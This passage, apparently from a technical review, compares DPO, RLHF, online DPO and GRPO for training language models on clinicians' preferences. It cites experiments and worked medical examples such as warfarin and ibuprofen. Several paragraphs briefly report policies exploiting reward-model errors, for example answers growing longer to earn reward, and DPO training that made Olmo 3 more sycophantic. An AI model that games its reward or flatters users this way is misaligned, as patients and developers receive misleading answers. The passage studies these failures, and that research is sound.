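| Cautious policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.562 | 0.10 |
| Runaway policy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.562 | 1.39 |

The DPO loss is the same whether C is an excellent answer or tells a patient on warfarin to double the dose, because C appears in no preference pair.

In RLHF the policy generates C during training, and each C receives a reward score and a KL penalty. Under the runaway policy, the penalty for each C is log(0.96/0.2), or 1.57. RLHF would settle on that policy only if the reward model scored C 4.16 points above A, which means predicting that 98% of people would prefer C to A. It would settle on the cautious policy only if C's score were 0.41 points below A's. A reward model trained without any answers like C could make the larger error, but it would have to be badly wrong.

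Song and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result. In their example, the implicit rewards of A and B are both slightly too low, so their probabilities add up to slightly less than 1 and C gets the rest. The reference model never gives C, so the KL divergence is infinite, however small the error. They prove that IPO has the same problem. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite. In practice, the danger is that training could make a rare answer common even if it never appears in the sampled pairs. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing anywhere in 5,000 pairs.

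The general theory concerns coverage, or how well the data represent the answers a policy might give. Song and colleagues define global coverage as a constant limit on the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for every possible policy and answer. Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage for a performance guarantee, while RLHF needs only local coverage. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the best RLHF policy from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β, so RLHF stays within that region.

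These guarantees are too loose to predict how a real model will behave. Llama 3 has at least 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and at least one of them has a reference probability below 10⁻⁵¹⁰, so the constant for global coverage must be above 10⁵¹⁰. The RLHF limit is also loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20, while the runaway policy's is only 1.39. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if its reward model could give C an unlimited score. Bounded scores, combined with a penalty on answers the policy generates, prevent this failure.

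They therefore propose a hybrid called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss but also samples answers from the policy, which need no labels, and applies the KL penalty to them. In the example, a policy that favours A over B by three to one has the smallest penalty when C has a probability of 0.22, close to where it started. On summaries of forum posts, HyPO reduced the KL divergence of a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 69 under DPO to 49, and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. The penalty keeps C near its original frequency whether or not C is safe, so if C is dangerous, somebody still has to compare it with a better answer.

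An increase in the probability of unseen answers can also be an improvement. Song and colleagues describe a simple model that represents one of three answers as exactly halfway between the other two. Suppose the middle answer mentions bleeding vaguely, and the other two are a reassurance and a clear warning. Labellers see only the reassurance and the vague answer, and prefer the vague one. Training on this preference can move the probabilities from a third each to 9% for the reassurance, 24% for the vague answer and 67% for the clear warning. Both of the compared answers become less likely, and the clear warning becomes more likely because it lies further along the same line in the model's internal representation. If the representation grouped the answers differently, training on the same labels could favour a worse answer.

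### Networks that cannot express the optimum

A network of a given size can represent only some policies. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a network cannot represent the best policy or the true reward. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the networks' limits could cause a difference between the methods. They judged each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. Their comparison includes online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and has them labelled during training.

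| What the networks can express | Result |
|---|---|
| The best policy and the true reward | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| The true reward but not the best policy | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse, even online |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO reaches the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| Neither, but both networks can express the same scores | RLHF and DPO perform equally; online DPO can beat both |
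| Neither, and one network can express more scores than the other | Either RLHF or DPO can win, depending on the task |

For example, two patients ask whether they can take ibuprofen. One takes warfarin and the other takes no medicines. The model can either warn about bleeding or reassure the patient. The warning has a true reward of 6 for the patient on warfarin and −1 for the other, who doesn't need it. Reassurance has a true reward of 0 for both. The two patients' questions are equally common, the reference model gives each answer half the time, and beta is 1.

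Suppose the policy is too crude to distinguish the patients and has to warn both equally often. An accurate reward model gives the warning an average score of 2.5, so the best RLHF policy warns 92% of the time. DPO uses only the labellers' choices. Labellers choose the warning 99.8% of the time for the warfarin patient and 27% for the other, so the DPO policy warns at the average rate of 63%. On Shi and colleagues' measure, RLHF achieves 1.89 and DPO 1.55. DPO does worse because labellers can't choose the warning more than 100% of the time, so even a very large danger adds little to the average. New pairs from the policy wouldn't help, since they would contain the same two answers in the same proportions for both patients.

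Now suppose the policy can distinguish the patients but the reward model can't. The reward model gives the warning a score of 0.55 in both cases, and RLHF produces a policy that warns both patients 63% of the time. DPO trains the policy directly, so the policy learns the optimal rates, warning the warfarin patient 99.8% of the time and the other patient 27% of the time. If neither network can distinguish the patients, both methods produce a policy that warns both patients 63% of the time.

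When both networks have the same limits, online DPO's advantage comes from which pairs of answers it compares. In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from answers sampled before reinforcement learning starts. A limited network might fit those answers well but be less accurate on others that the policy later gives more often. Online DPO keeps collecting comparisons of the answers the policy currently gives, so the network fits those best. The proof shows only that online DPO can have this advantage in some tasks.

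Shi and colleagues argue that, in language models, the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model only scores finished answers, whereas a policy must choose each token before the rest of the answer is written. Its best choice therefore depends on how the reference model would probably continue and what reward each continuation would receive. This may explain why a small reward model can be good enough to train a much larger policy. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

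The experiments testing the theory used GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. Freezing the first half of the network's layers limited the policy, and training only the last layers limited the reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was accurate and the policy was limited, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited. Online DPO also did better when both were limited, apparently because the reward model was the weaker of the two. The results match the theory, but the accurate reward model was the true reward itself, which no medical team would have.

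### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, both methods make errors even if the networks could express the optimum. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF can need far fewer pairs than DPO when the reward is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few of the features a network could use. For example, the reward for an answer about ibuprofen might depend mostly on whether it mentions bleeding, names an alternative and suggests calling the prescriber.

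In one example, a model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. Training the reward model with a method that pushes unnecessary weights to zero keeps its squared error after n comparisons to at most about √(k log d / n), ignoring constants and minor factors. DPO's squared error is at least about d/n. DPO's implicit reward can't benefit in the same way because the policy also has to learn which second tokens the reference model is likely to write, and that can depend on all d features even when the reward depends on only a few.

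Suppose there are 10,000 features and only 10 matter. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes about 9,200 comparisons for the reward model and at least 100,000 for DPO. But DPO's bound shrinks faster as data accumulate. Beyond about 1.1 million comparisons, it falls below the reward model's, and the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF. The reward model also needs a training method designed for sparse rewards, which ordinary reward model training does not include.

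Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. When data were scarce, the separate reward model learned both kinds of preference more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. This result is more relevant to clinical projects than the theorem, since clinicians rarely label millions of pairs, but the experiment measured only how well each method scores answers.

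An earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), is less favourable to RLHF. It assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of d features and measures reward without the KL penalty. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the statistical error with n comparisons is about √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. At a beta of 0.1, DPO has the smaller error once there are more than about 100 comparisons per feature. Which method needs less data depends on how simple the reward is, how many pairs are available and how large beta is, so neither analysis supports a general rule.

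### Reaching the optimum

Developers stop training before either method fully reaches its optimum, and the two methods approach it differently. In the earlier film-review experiment, for example, PPO fell short of the optimum even with the true reward.

Online DPO updates can approximate updates on the RLHF objective if the training pairs are sampled in a particular way. Shi and colleagues analyse a scheme that draws some pairs from the current policy and others from versions of it shifted towards and away from the reference model. The approximation gets worse as reward differences grow. In their GPT-2-large tests, which multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF had a clear advantage when the multiplier was 4.

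Longer training isn't always safer. Song and colleagues trained DPO and HyPO for five passes over the summarisation data, and DPO drifted further from the reference model. Extra passes over a fixed set of pairs can increase the margins between the answers in those pairs, but they add no information about other answers.

### When both methods reach a bad optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose another condition for equality. They claim that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the best RLHF policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Their condition uses the log ratio of the two answers, which is the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. The formula for the best policy gives

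log ratio under the best policy = log ratio under the reference model + reward gap / β

so the preferred answer becomes the more likely one only if the reference log ratio is above −(reward gap / β).

Suppose the reference log ratio is −8, so the reference model is about 3,000 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one. With a reward gap of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, the best policy raises the log ratio by 5, to −3. That policy is still about 20 times as likely to give the rejected answer, so the condition fails.

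DPO still matches RLHF here. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62% of labellers choose the higher-reward answer and 38% choose the other. Averaged over both groups, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5. At a beta of 0.1, that margin raises the log ratio by 5, to −3, as in RLHF. Raising the log ratio to 0 would increase the average loss from 0.663 to 0.673.

Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they count only the labels in favour of the preferred answer when proving that their condition is necessary. On those labels alone, moving from −3 to 0 reduces the loss from 0.474 to 0.371, and the loss would keep falling indefinitely. This is the same problem that arises with unanimous labels, and it would occur from any starting point, including one that satisfies their condition. When they argue that the condition is sufficient, they use the true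 proportions of labels, and a formula later in the same appendix gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF. The condition therefore doesn't tell a developer when the two methods will agree.

They are right, however, that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer, as in the earlier worked pair. They acknowledge that RLHF also ends with such a policy in this example, because the KL penalty would outweigh the reward gained from a larger change. Switching from DPO to RLHF therefore wouldn't help. If developers reduced beta below 0.0625, the preferred answer would become the more likely one, and at 0.05 its log ratio would reach +2. They could also start from a better reference model.

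The paper reports that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. This figure may exaggerate the problem. The average reward gap divided by beta was 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with that advantage would win just 50.5% of comparisons, so either the preferences were almost tied or the scores were on a different scale. The reference log ratios varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 47. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected text a higher probability. This share depends partly on length and wording, because each extra token reduces a text's probability. A model could also spread its probability over thousands of different warnings, each less likely than one stock reassurance, and still warn most patients.

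Yang and colleagues add that DPO can stall before the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one, because the gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows. With a beta of 0.1 and a starting log-probability gap of −8, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.31 by the time the two answers are equally likely, which would hardly stop training. With a starting gap of −47, it falls to 0.009, so the concern is reasonable for extreme pairs.

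Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring preferred answers. In the resulting loss, the margin has to overcome an extra amount before a pair counts as satisfied:

−log σ(margin − γ(1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)))

Here γ sets the strength of the correction, and a γ of zero gives ordinary DPO. The correction is larger when the reference model gives the answers a low probability. It would be enormous if applied literally to whole answers. For the answer with a log probability of −40 in the earlier worked example, 1/π_ref is about 2 × 10¹⁷. A usable version needs rescaling, such as an average over tokens.

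To test CPO with poor starting points, the team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then trained it on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 15–17% for DPO and 24–28% for CPO. CPO therefore seems useful when the reference model is poor. The experiment didn't include RLHF, so it can't show whether RLHF would have done better.

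A second version, E-CPOC, requires the log ratio of every pair to exceed a chosen minimum, and needs no reward model. It assumes the smallest possible reward gap, so it tends to overcorrect. With a minimum of 1 in the example above, the optimal log ratio is about 6, which makes the preferred answer 400 times as likely as the other, although only 62% of labellers chose it. No policy can meet the requirement if two clinicians disagree about the same pair, because it would have to favour each answer over the other. The paper gives no experimental results for this version.

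## Choosing between DPO and RLHF in practice

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning beats DPO when DPO trains once on a fixed set of preference pairs. When the pairs come from the current policy, DPO often does about as well. Nearly all of this evidence concerns chat, summarisation, mathematics and programming, although the later section on training includes a comparison of DPO with GRPO for infertility treatment.

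### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* For dialogue they used the same Anthropic conversations as Rafailov and colleagues, and for safety they used SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 comparisons. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both datasets and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds on new answers from the latest model.

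| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness relative to an existing model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

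GPT-4 compared the two methods' dialogue answers directly and chose PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. Both methods produced safe answers on the safety data, but PPO's were much more helpful.

DPO also needed more preparation to produce safe answers. Starting from a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. To get DPO to 95.8%, the team first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the dataset, then removed every pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. DPO was therefore much more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between the preference pairs and the model's own answers.

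The programming results are less relevant to clinicians' preferences. In those experiments, PPO's reward depended on whether a program passed its tests, so there was no learned reward model whose errors could affect the policy.

PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no extra techniques, it solved only 18% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%. A team that stopped at the first version would have concluded that iterative DPO was better.

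PPO and DPO differ in several ways, so these results don't identify the cause of the gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed one difference by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline policies trained on fixed pairs of answers, while the online policies trained on pairs of their own current answers, labelled by a preference model that had learned from the same fixed pairs. The team used a larger model, with 11 billion parameters, instead of human labellers.

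At the same KL divergence from the reference model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference can't be due to the loss. These policies had only 770 million parameters, but the gap persisted with larger ones.

Tang and colleagues then tried to give the offline method the same advantages. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. This helped little on three of the four datasets, even though the answers and labels were the same as in the online run. Training on answers from a much better policy also failed to close the gap. But light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs apparently need to be close to the policy's current output but don't have to be perfectly up to date.

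### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with a loop:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model, a program or a person judges them.
3. The best and worst answers form a preference pair.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy on these pairs.
5. The updated policy writes the next set of answers, and the cycle repeats.

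Fully online DPO repeats the cycle after every update, whereas iterative DPO usually works through a whole dataset before sampling again. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested both extremes and some settings in between, which they call semi-online. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran separate experiments on mathematics, where a program checked the final answer, and on real users' requests to ChatGPT, where an existing reward model scored the replies.

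| Method | Updates between new samples | Math500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never resampled | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline and online DPO used the same loss and source of labels, so online DPO's improvement comes mainly from training on fresh answers. Online DPO and GRPO, in the last two rows, both use fresh answers but have different losses. Online DPO did better on one chat test and GRPO on the other, and their mathematics scores differed by less than the margin of error. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of answers to train on.

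Other variants of the DPO loss haven't changed that picture much. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 19 of them with DPO on school mathematics, using a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better. But with only five runs of each and a strict threshold for significance, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The best variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and still fell short of the threshold. One variant, SimPO, was the worst at this size and the best at 7 billion parameters, so rankings from small models are a poor guide to larger ones.

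In Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO on the dialogue score. It closed the whole gap on safety, reaching 99.7% after two rounds, but did not improve helpfulness. On programming it was worse than the SFT model. Online DPO did much better on Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics problems, which, like the programming tasks, had automatic checks. One possible reason is that Lanchantin and colleagues sampled new answers at least every 100 updates. Another is that they skipped any problem the model always got wrong, whereas Xu and colleagues inserted a correct program from the dataset, which the model might never have written itself.

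### Why a reward model can help

In most of the chat experiments above, a reward model labelled the fresh answers. If that model learned from the original pairs, neither it nor sampling more answers from the policy can add information about people's preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore asked why labelling fresh answers this way improves the result.

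Researchers trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts. Ordinary DPO and the reward model were trained on the same preference pairs and started from the same SFT model. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Only the training data differed between the two versions of DPO. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries in three repeated experiments. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through DPO on the original pairs, without new human labels.

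The team tested several explanations for the gap. Extra training didn't account for it, because it remained when both versions took the same number of steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, so the benefit didn't seem to come simply from having more pairs. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original answers came from one SFT model, which counts against the explanation that the reward model was better at learning from varied data.

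They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under it. DPO has to find the policy directly from the pairs, although many policies fit them equally well. Shi and colleagues make a similar argument, that the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's.

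Some evidence supports the hypothesis that good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that the rule for judging summaries was simple. The reward models also predicted people's choices on new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. But these tests covered only one task, and a subtle medical error may be as hard to recognise as it is to avoid.

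A reward model can also make the policy worse. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the policy's answers moved away from the original data, and policies eventually got worse with more training. Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model gave higher scores to long answers, so the answers grew longer. Training on chat alone also cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3 and kept the improvement in chat.

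### GRPO and answers a program can check

GRPO needs many scores for fresh answers, which a program can supply cheaply when a question has a known answer. Suppose the question is how many millilitres of a medicine to give a child of a certain weight. One GRPO update then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. A program gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0.
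3. The advantage of each answer is its score minus the group's average. If two are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. A clipped update like PPO's makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

GRPO replaces PPO's value model with the average reward of a group of sampled answers. *AgentArk* (2026) compared the two methods with the same reward models and found almost no difference in accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, both scored between 49% and 50.1%, and GRPO needed much less computing.

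Rewards that a program can check have drawn developers towards reinforcement learning because they remove two of its main problems: the need for people to label new answers, and the use of a learned reward model whose mistakes the policy can exploit. Lambert notes that GRPO is particularly popular for reasoning tasks. A program can still reward a correct dose that follows from faulty reasoning or comes with dangerous advice.

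The benefit may also be narrower than it appears from the headline scores. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on the school mathematics test, against 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for SFT. On a harder mathematics test, the trained models were all within 0.54 points of each other. Li attributes much of the difference on the school test to answers being in the expected format. Li did not run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

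GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, about 92% of groups will contain no correct answer. A preference pair can supply one, which may be why DPO did far better than GRPO in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026). The task was to base answers on text in the prompt, which the starting models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) seldom did in training. GRPO improved this only slightly, while DPO raised it nearly to the maximum. A hospital that wants a model to follow its own drug guideline could face the same problem if the model usually answers from memory.

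*StatLLaMA* (2026) also favoured DPO for a model specialised in statistics. Two GRPO runs scored 55.4% and 57.2% on school mathematics, and DPO from the same SFT model scored 57.9%. These differences are small, but the project chose a DPO model for its final stage.

### Where developers still use DPO

Some developers now use DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, this sequence gave better overall results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. On benchmarks that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval, the model trained with DPO first often kept its advantage.

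Most of the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 didn't come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of them paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model, marked as preferred, with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A GPT model judged another 125,000. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo this. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone caused less sycophancy than training on the other set alone, so the way developers make the pairs affects how sycophantic the model becomes. In medicine, a sycophantic model might agree with a patient who wrongly believes that ibuprofen is harmless.

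*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, ends with RLHF instead. This last stage is for qualities that no program can check, such as a concise and helpful style. It uses prompts from the Anthropic conversations but not their human labels, because an existing open reward model scores all the new answers. The developers also tried a more varied set of prompts, but the reward model had difficulty scoring the answers reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. A hospital that used a general reward model for clinical questions would run the same risk.

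### A decision procedure for a hospital or research group

These experiments don't give exact thresholds for a medical project, but they suggest an order in which to make the decisions.

1. Check access to the model's weights. A group that has them can use any of the methods. A group that reaches a model only through a company's service can use DPO only if the company offers it for that model, so it should confirm this before paying clinicians to label anything. If DPO isn't available, the group can still train a reward model on clinicians' preferences and use it to choose among several answers from the company's model.

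2. Find out which questions a program can check. Dose calculations and extracting a value from a record may qualify, while advice to a worried patient generally won't. For the checkable questions, sample eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts. If many groups contain both right and wrong answers, GRPO is a sensible choice. If nearly all the answers are wrong, start with SFT or with DPO pairs that include a correct answer.

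3. Count the clinician labels. For questions that need human judgement, a group with a few thousand pairs can begin with ordinary DPO, preferably on answers from its own SFT model. It should also train a reward model on the same pairs and test both on about 400 others. At an accuracy of around 70%, a test of that size has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. If the reward model is clearly more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, it can label fresh answers for a round of online DPO. If neither is much better than chance, the group needs better or more labels, and changing the algorithm is unlikely to help.

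4. Decide whether clinicians can label new answers during training. They can't do so after every update, but they could work in rounds. A group that can afford 5,000 comparisons might spend 3,000 on answers from the SFT model and 1,000 on each of two later rounds. Nobody in the experiments above tested this split with human labellers. The case for it is that later labels would cover the mistakes the trained model actually makes, including any that a reward model has missed.

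5. Match the method to the computing budget. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) gives some idea of the cost for models trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Three passes over the data took an estimated 33 hours for DPO on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 11 hours for SFT. GRPO used four of these processors. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 larger ones for their main experiments. With one or two processors, a group can still run DPO in rounds by generating all the new answers first and training afterwards.

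A hospital with 3,000 pharmacist labels, an open model and one processor would therefore start with ordinary DPO. It would try a second round on fresh answers if its reward model predicted the pharmacists' choices well. It would have little reason to attempt PPO. If it also had thousands of dose calculations with known answers, it could rent more processors and add a GRPO stage for these calculations.

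## Designing the comparisons that clinicians judge

A group that wants a few thousand clinician labels has to choose the prompts, the model that answers them, the clinicians who judge the answers, the question those clinicians are asked and the options they can choose from. A mistake in any of these choices ends up in the labels, and a better training algorithm won't remove it.

MedArena, a website where clinicians compare language models, shows most of these choices in practice. A clinician types a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and replies "A", "B", "tie" or "neither", with the option of adding a reason. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report 1,571 preferences from 357 credentialed clinicians, covering 12 commercial models up to 1 November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o.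 The website exists to rank models, but a group could collect training pairs in much the same way.

### Which prompts

Exam questions are easy to obtain, but they come with an answer key, which makes clinicians' preferences largely unnecessary. They also differ from the questions people ask. Only about a third of the questions on MedArena were about the kind of medical knowledge that exams test. Another third were about treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth were cases to diagnose. The rest included requests for letters, note templates and explanations for patients. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician wrote more than one message before choosing.

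Clinicians' questions suit a model for clinicians. One MedArena user asked for the intubating dose of propofol, which a patient would not normally need to know. A group building a model for patients should start from patients' messages, including vague ones that leave out important information.

The prompts must also be hard enough to produce different answers. In comparisons of general chatbots, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found ties more common on very easy questions (risk ratio 1.37) and highly objective ones (1.35). A large share of ties may therefore mean the prompts are too easy.

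*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on harder prompts from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers and mark each one from −2 to +2 on several criteria. It analysed 26,804 comparisons from more than 700 clinicians. Clinicians gave a failing mark for accuracy (−1 or −2) to 24% of answers to shorter prompts and 39% of answers to longer ones. In pathology, 38% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. The endocrinology prompts averaged only 15 words, so this gap may partly reflect easier questions. A group that collected only prompts like these would have few dangerous answers to train its model to avoid.

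### Which model writes the answers

The group's own SFT model is the natural source of answers to compare, because DPO works best on answers close to what the policy already writes. Answers from several other models would be more varied, but if one model wins almost every comparison, the policy can learn that model's style instead of its medical content. *DCRM* (2025) describes datasets in which the stronger model's answer always counts as preferred, and clinicians' choices can produce nearly the same pattern. Developers can check for this risk by testing how well length and formatting alone predict the labels.

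The SFT model also has to write reasonably good answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend most on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps in score but different overall quality. Training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points better across general benchmarks than training on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. If clinicians dislike most of what the SFT model writes, the group should improve the model before paying for more comparisons.

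Another option is to sample many answers and choose which two to show. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected answer whose reward is two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If rewards follow a normal distribution, about 2% of answers score that low, and a batch of eight has a 17% chance of containing one, so the method needs many samples. It also needs a reliable reward model, which a group collecting its first clinician labels is unlikely to have.

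### Who judges

MedArena checks credentials through Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, or through the national number assigned to licensed US providers. Clinicians outside the US must submit credentials, but nobody verifies them. Over 84% of users who gave their profession were doctors, and 62% of users had at least five years' licensed experience.

A licensed clinician may still be unable to judge a particular answer. MedArena's users ask their own questions, which makes the questions realistic, but people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may miss a mistake that is stated confidently. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too often.

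Clinicians may also decide without reading everything. The median MedArena comparison took 55 seconds. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, or roughly 1,400 words in total. At 250 words a minute, reading both would take about five and a half minutes, but only about a tenth of comparisons lasted longer. Many clinicians must have skimmed or stopped once they had seen enough. Shorter answers would make careful reading more likely.

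For training data, the group should send each question to a clinician who handles that kind of question at work. An anticoagulation pharmacist is a good judge of the warfarin pair, but a dermatologist probably isn't. The group can also ask clinicians how sure they are. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), three clinicians rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every choice. The questions may have gone to the wrong people if confidence is low across a whole topic, or if specialists and generalists consistently differ on the same pairs.

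### What the clinicians are asked

The simplest question to ask clinicians is which answer is better overall. They can answer it quickly, but the label doesn't show why they chose that answer. MedArena users explained 153 of their 1,571 preferences. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth references or up-to-date guidelines. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity.

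These reasons show that an overall preference is often a judgement about something other than correctness. They don't mean that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy, because if both answers are accurate, clinicians have to choose on other grounds. The reasons also come from fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and a language model sorted each into a single category.

Preferred answers on MedArena were significantly longer, but length had no significant effect in Wu and colleagues' full statistical model. Both findings can hold because the full model also accounts for which language model wrote each answer and how the answer was formatted.

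Suppose model X's answers are more medically accurate than model Y's, and are longer in 80% of comparisons. Clinicians prefer X's answer 70% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter. The longer answer then wins 62% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), even though length doesn't influence the clinicians' choices.

However, the full model doesn't rule out an effect of length. The estimate for length was 0.118, with a 95% interval from −0.073 to 0.322. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length would therefore multiply the odds of winning by about 1.13, or by 1.38 at the upper end of the interval. Formatting had significant effects, with bold text making an answer more likely to win and lists making it less likely. Adjusting for style changed the order of the top three models but left the overall ranking similar.

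A stable ranking gives little assurance that the comparisons are suitable for DPO training. The DPO loss does not adjust for who wrote an answer, so if the preferred answers are longer, the policy can learn to write longer ones. The later section on training explains how to recognise this.

Separate marks for safety and style make the labels easier to interpret. Elhassan and colleagues examined about 5,200 comparisons in which the same clinician had also marked both answers:

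| Criterion | Preferred answer marked lower | Both marked the same | Preferred answer marked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |

They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, partly because the preferred answer was no safer in 46% of comparisons. But in most of those cases the clinician had given both answers the same mark for harmlessness, so the choice had to rest on something else. Clinicians seldom chose an answer they considered less safe. The better conclusion is that many preferences carry no information about safety, and a developer can't tell this from the overall choice alone.

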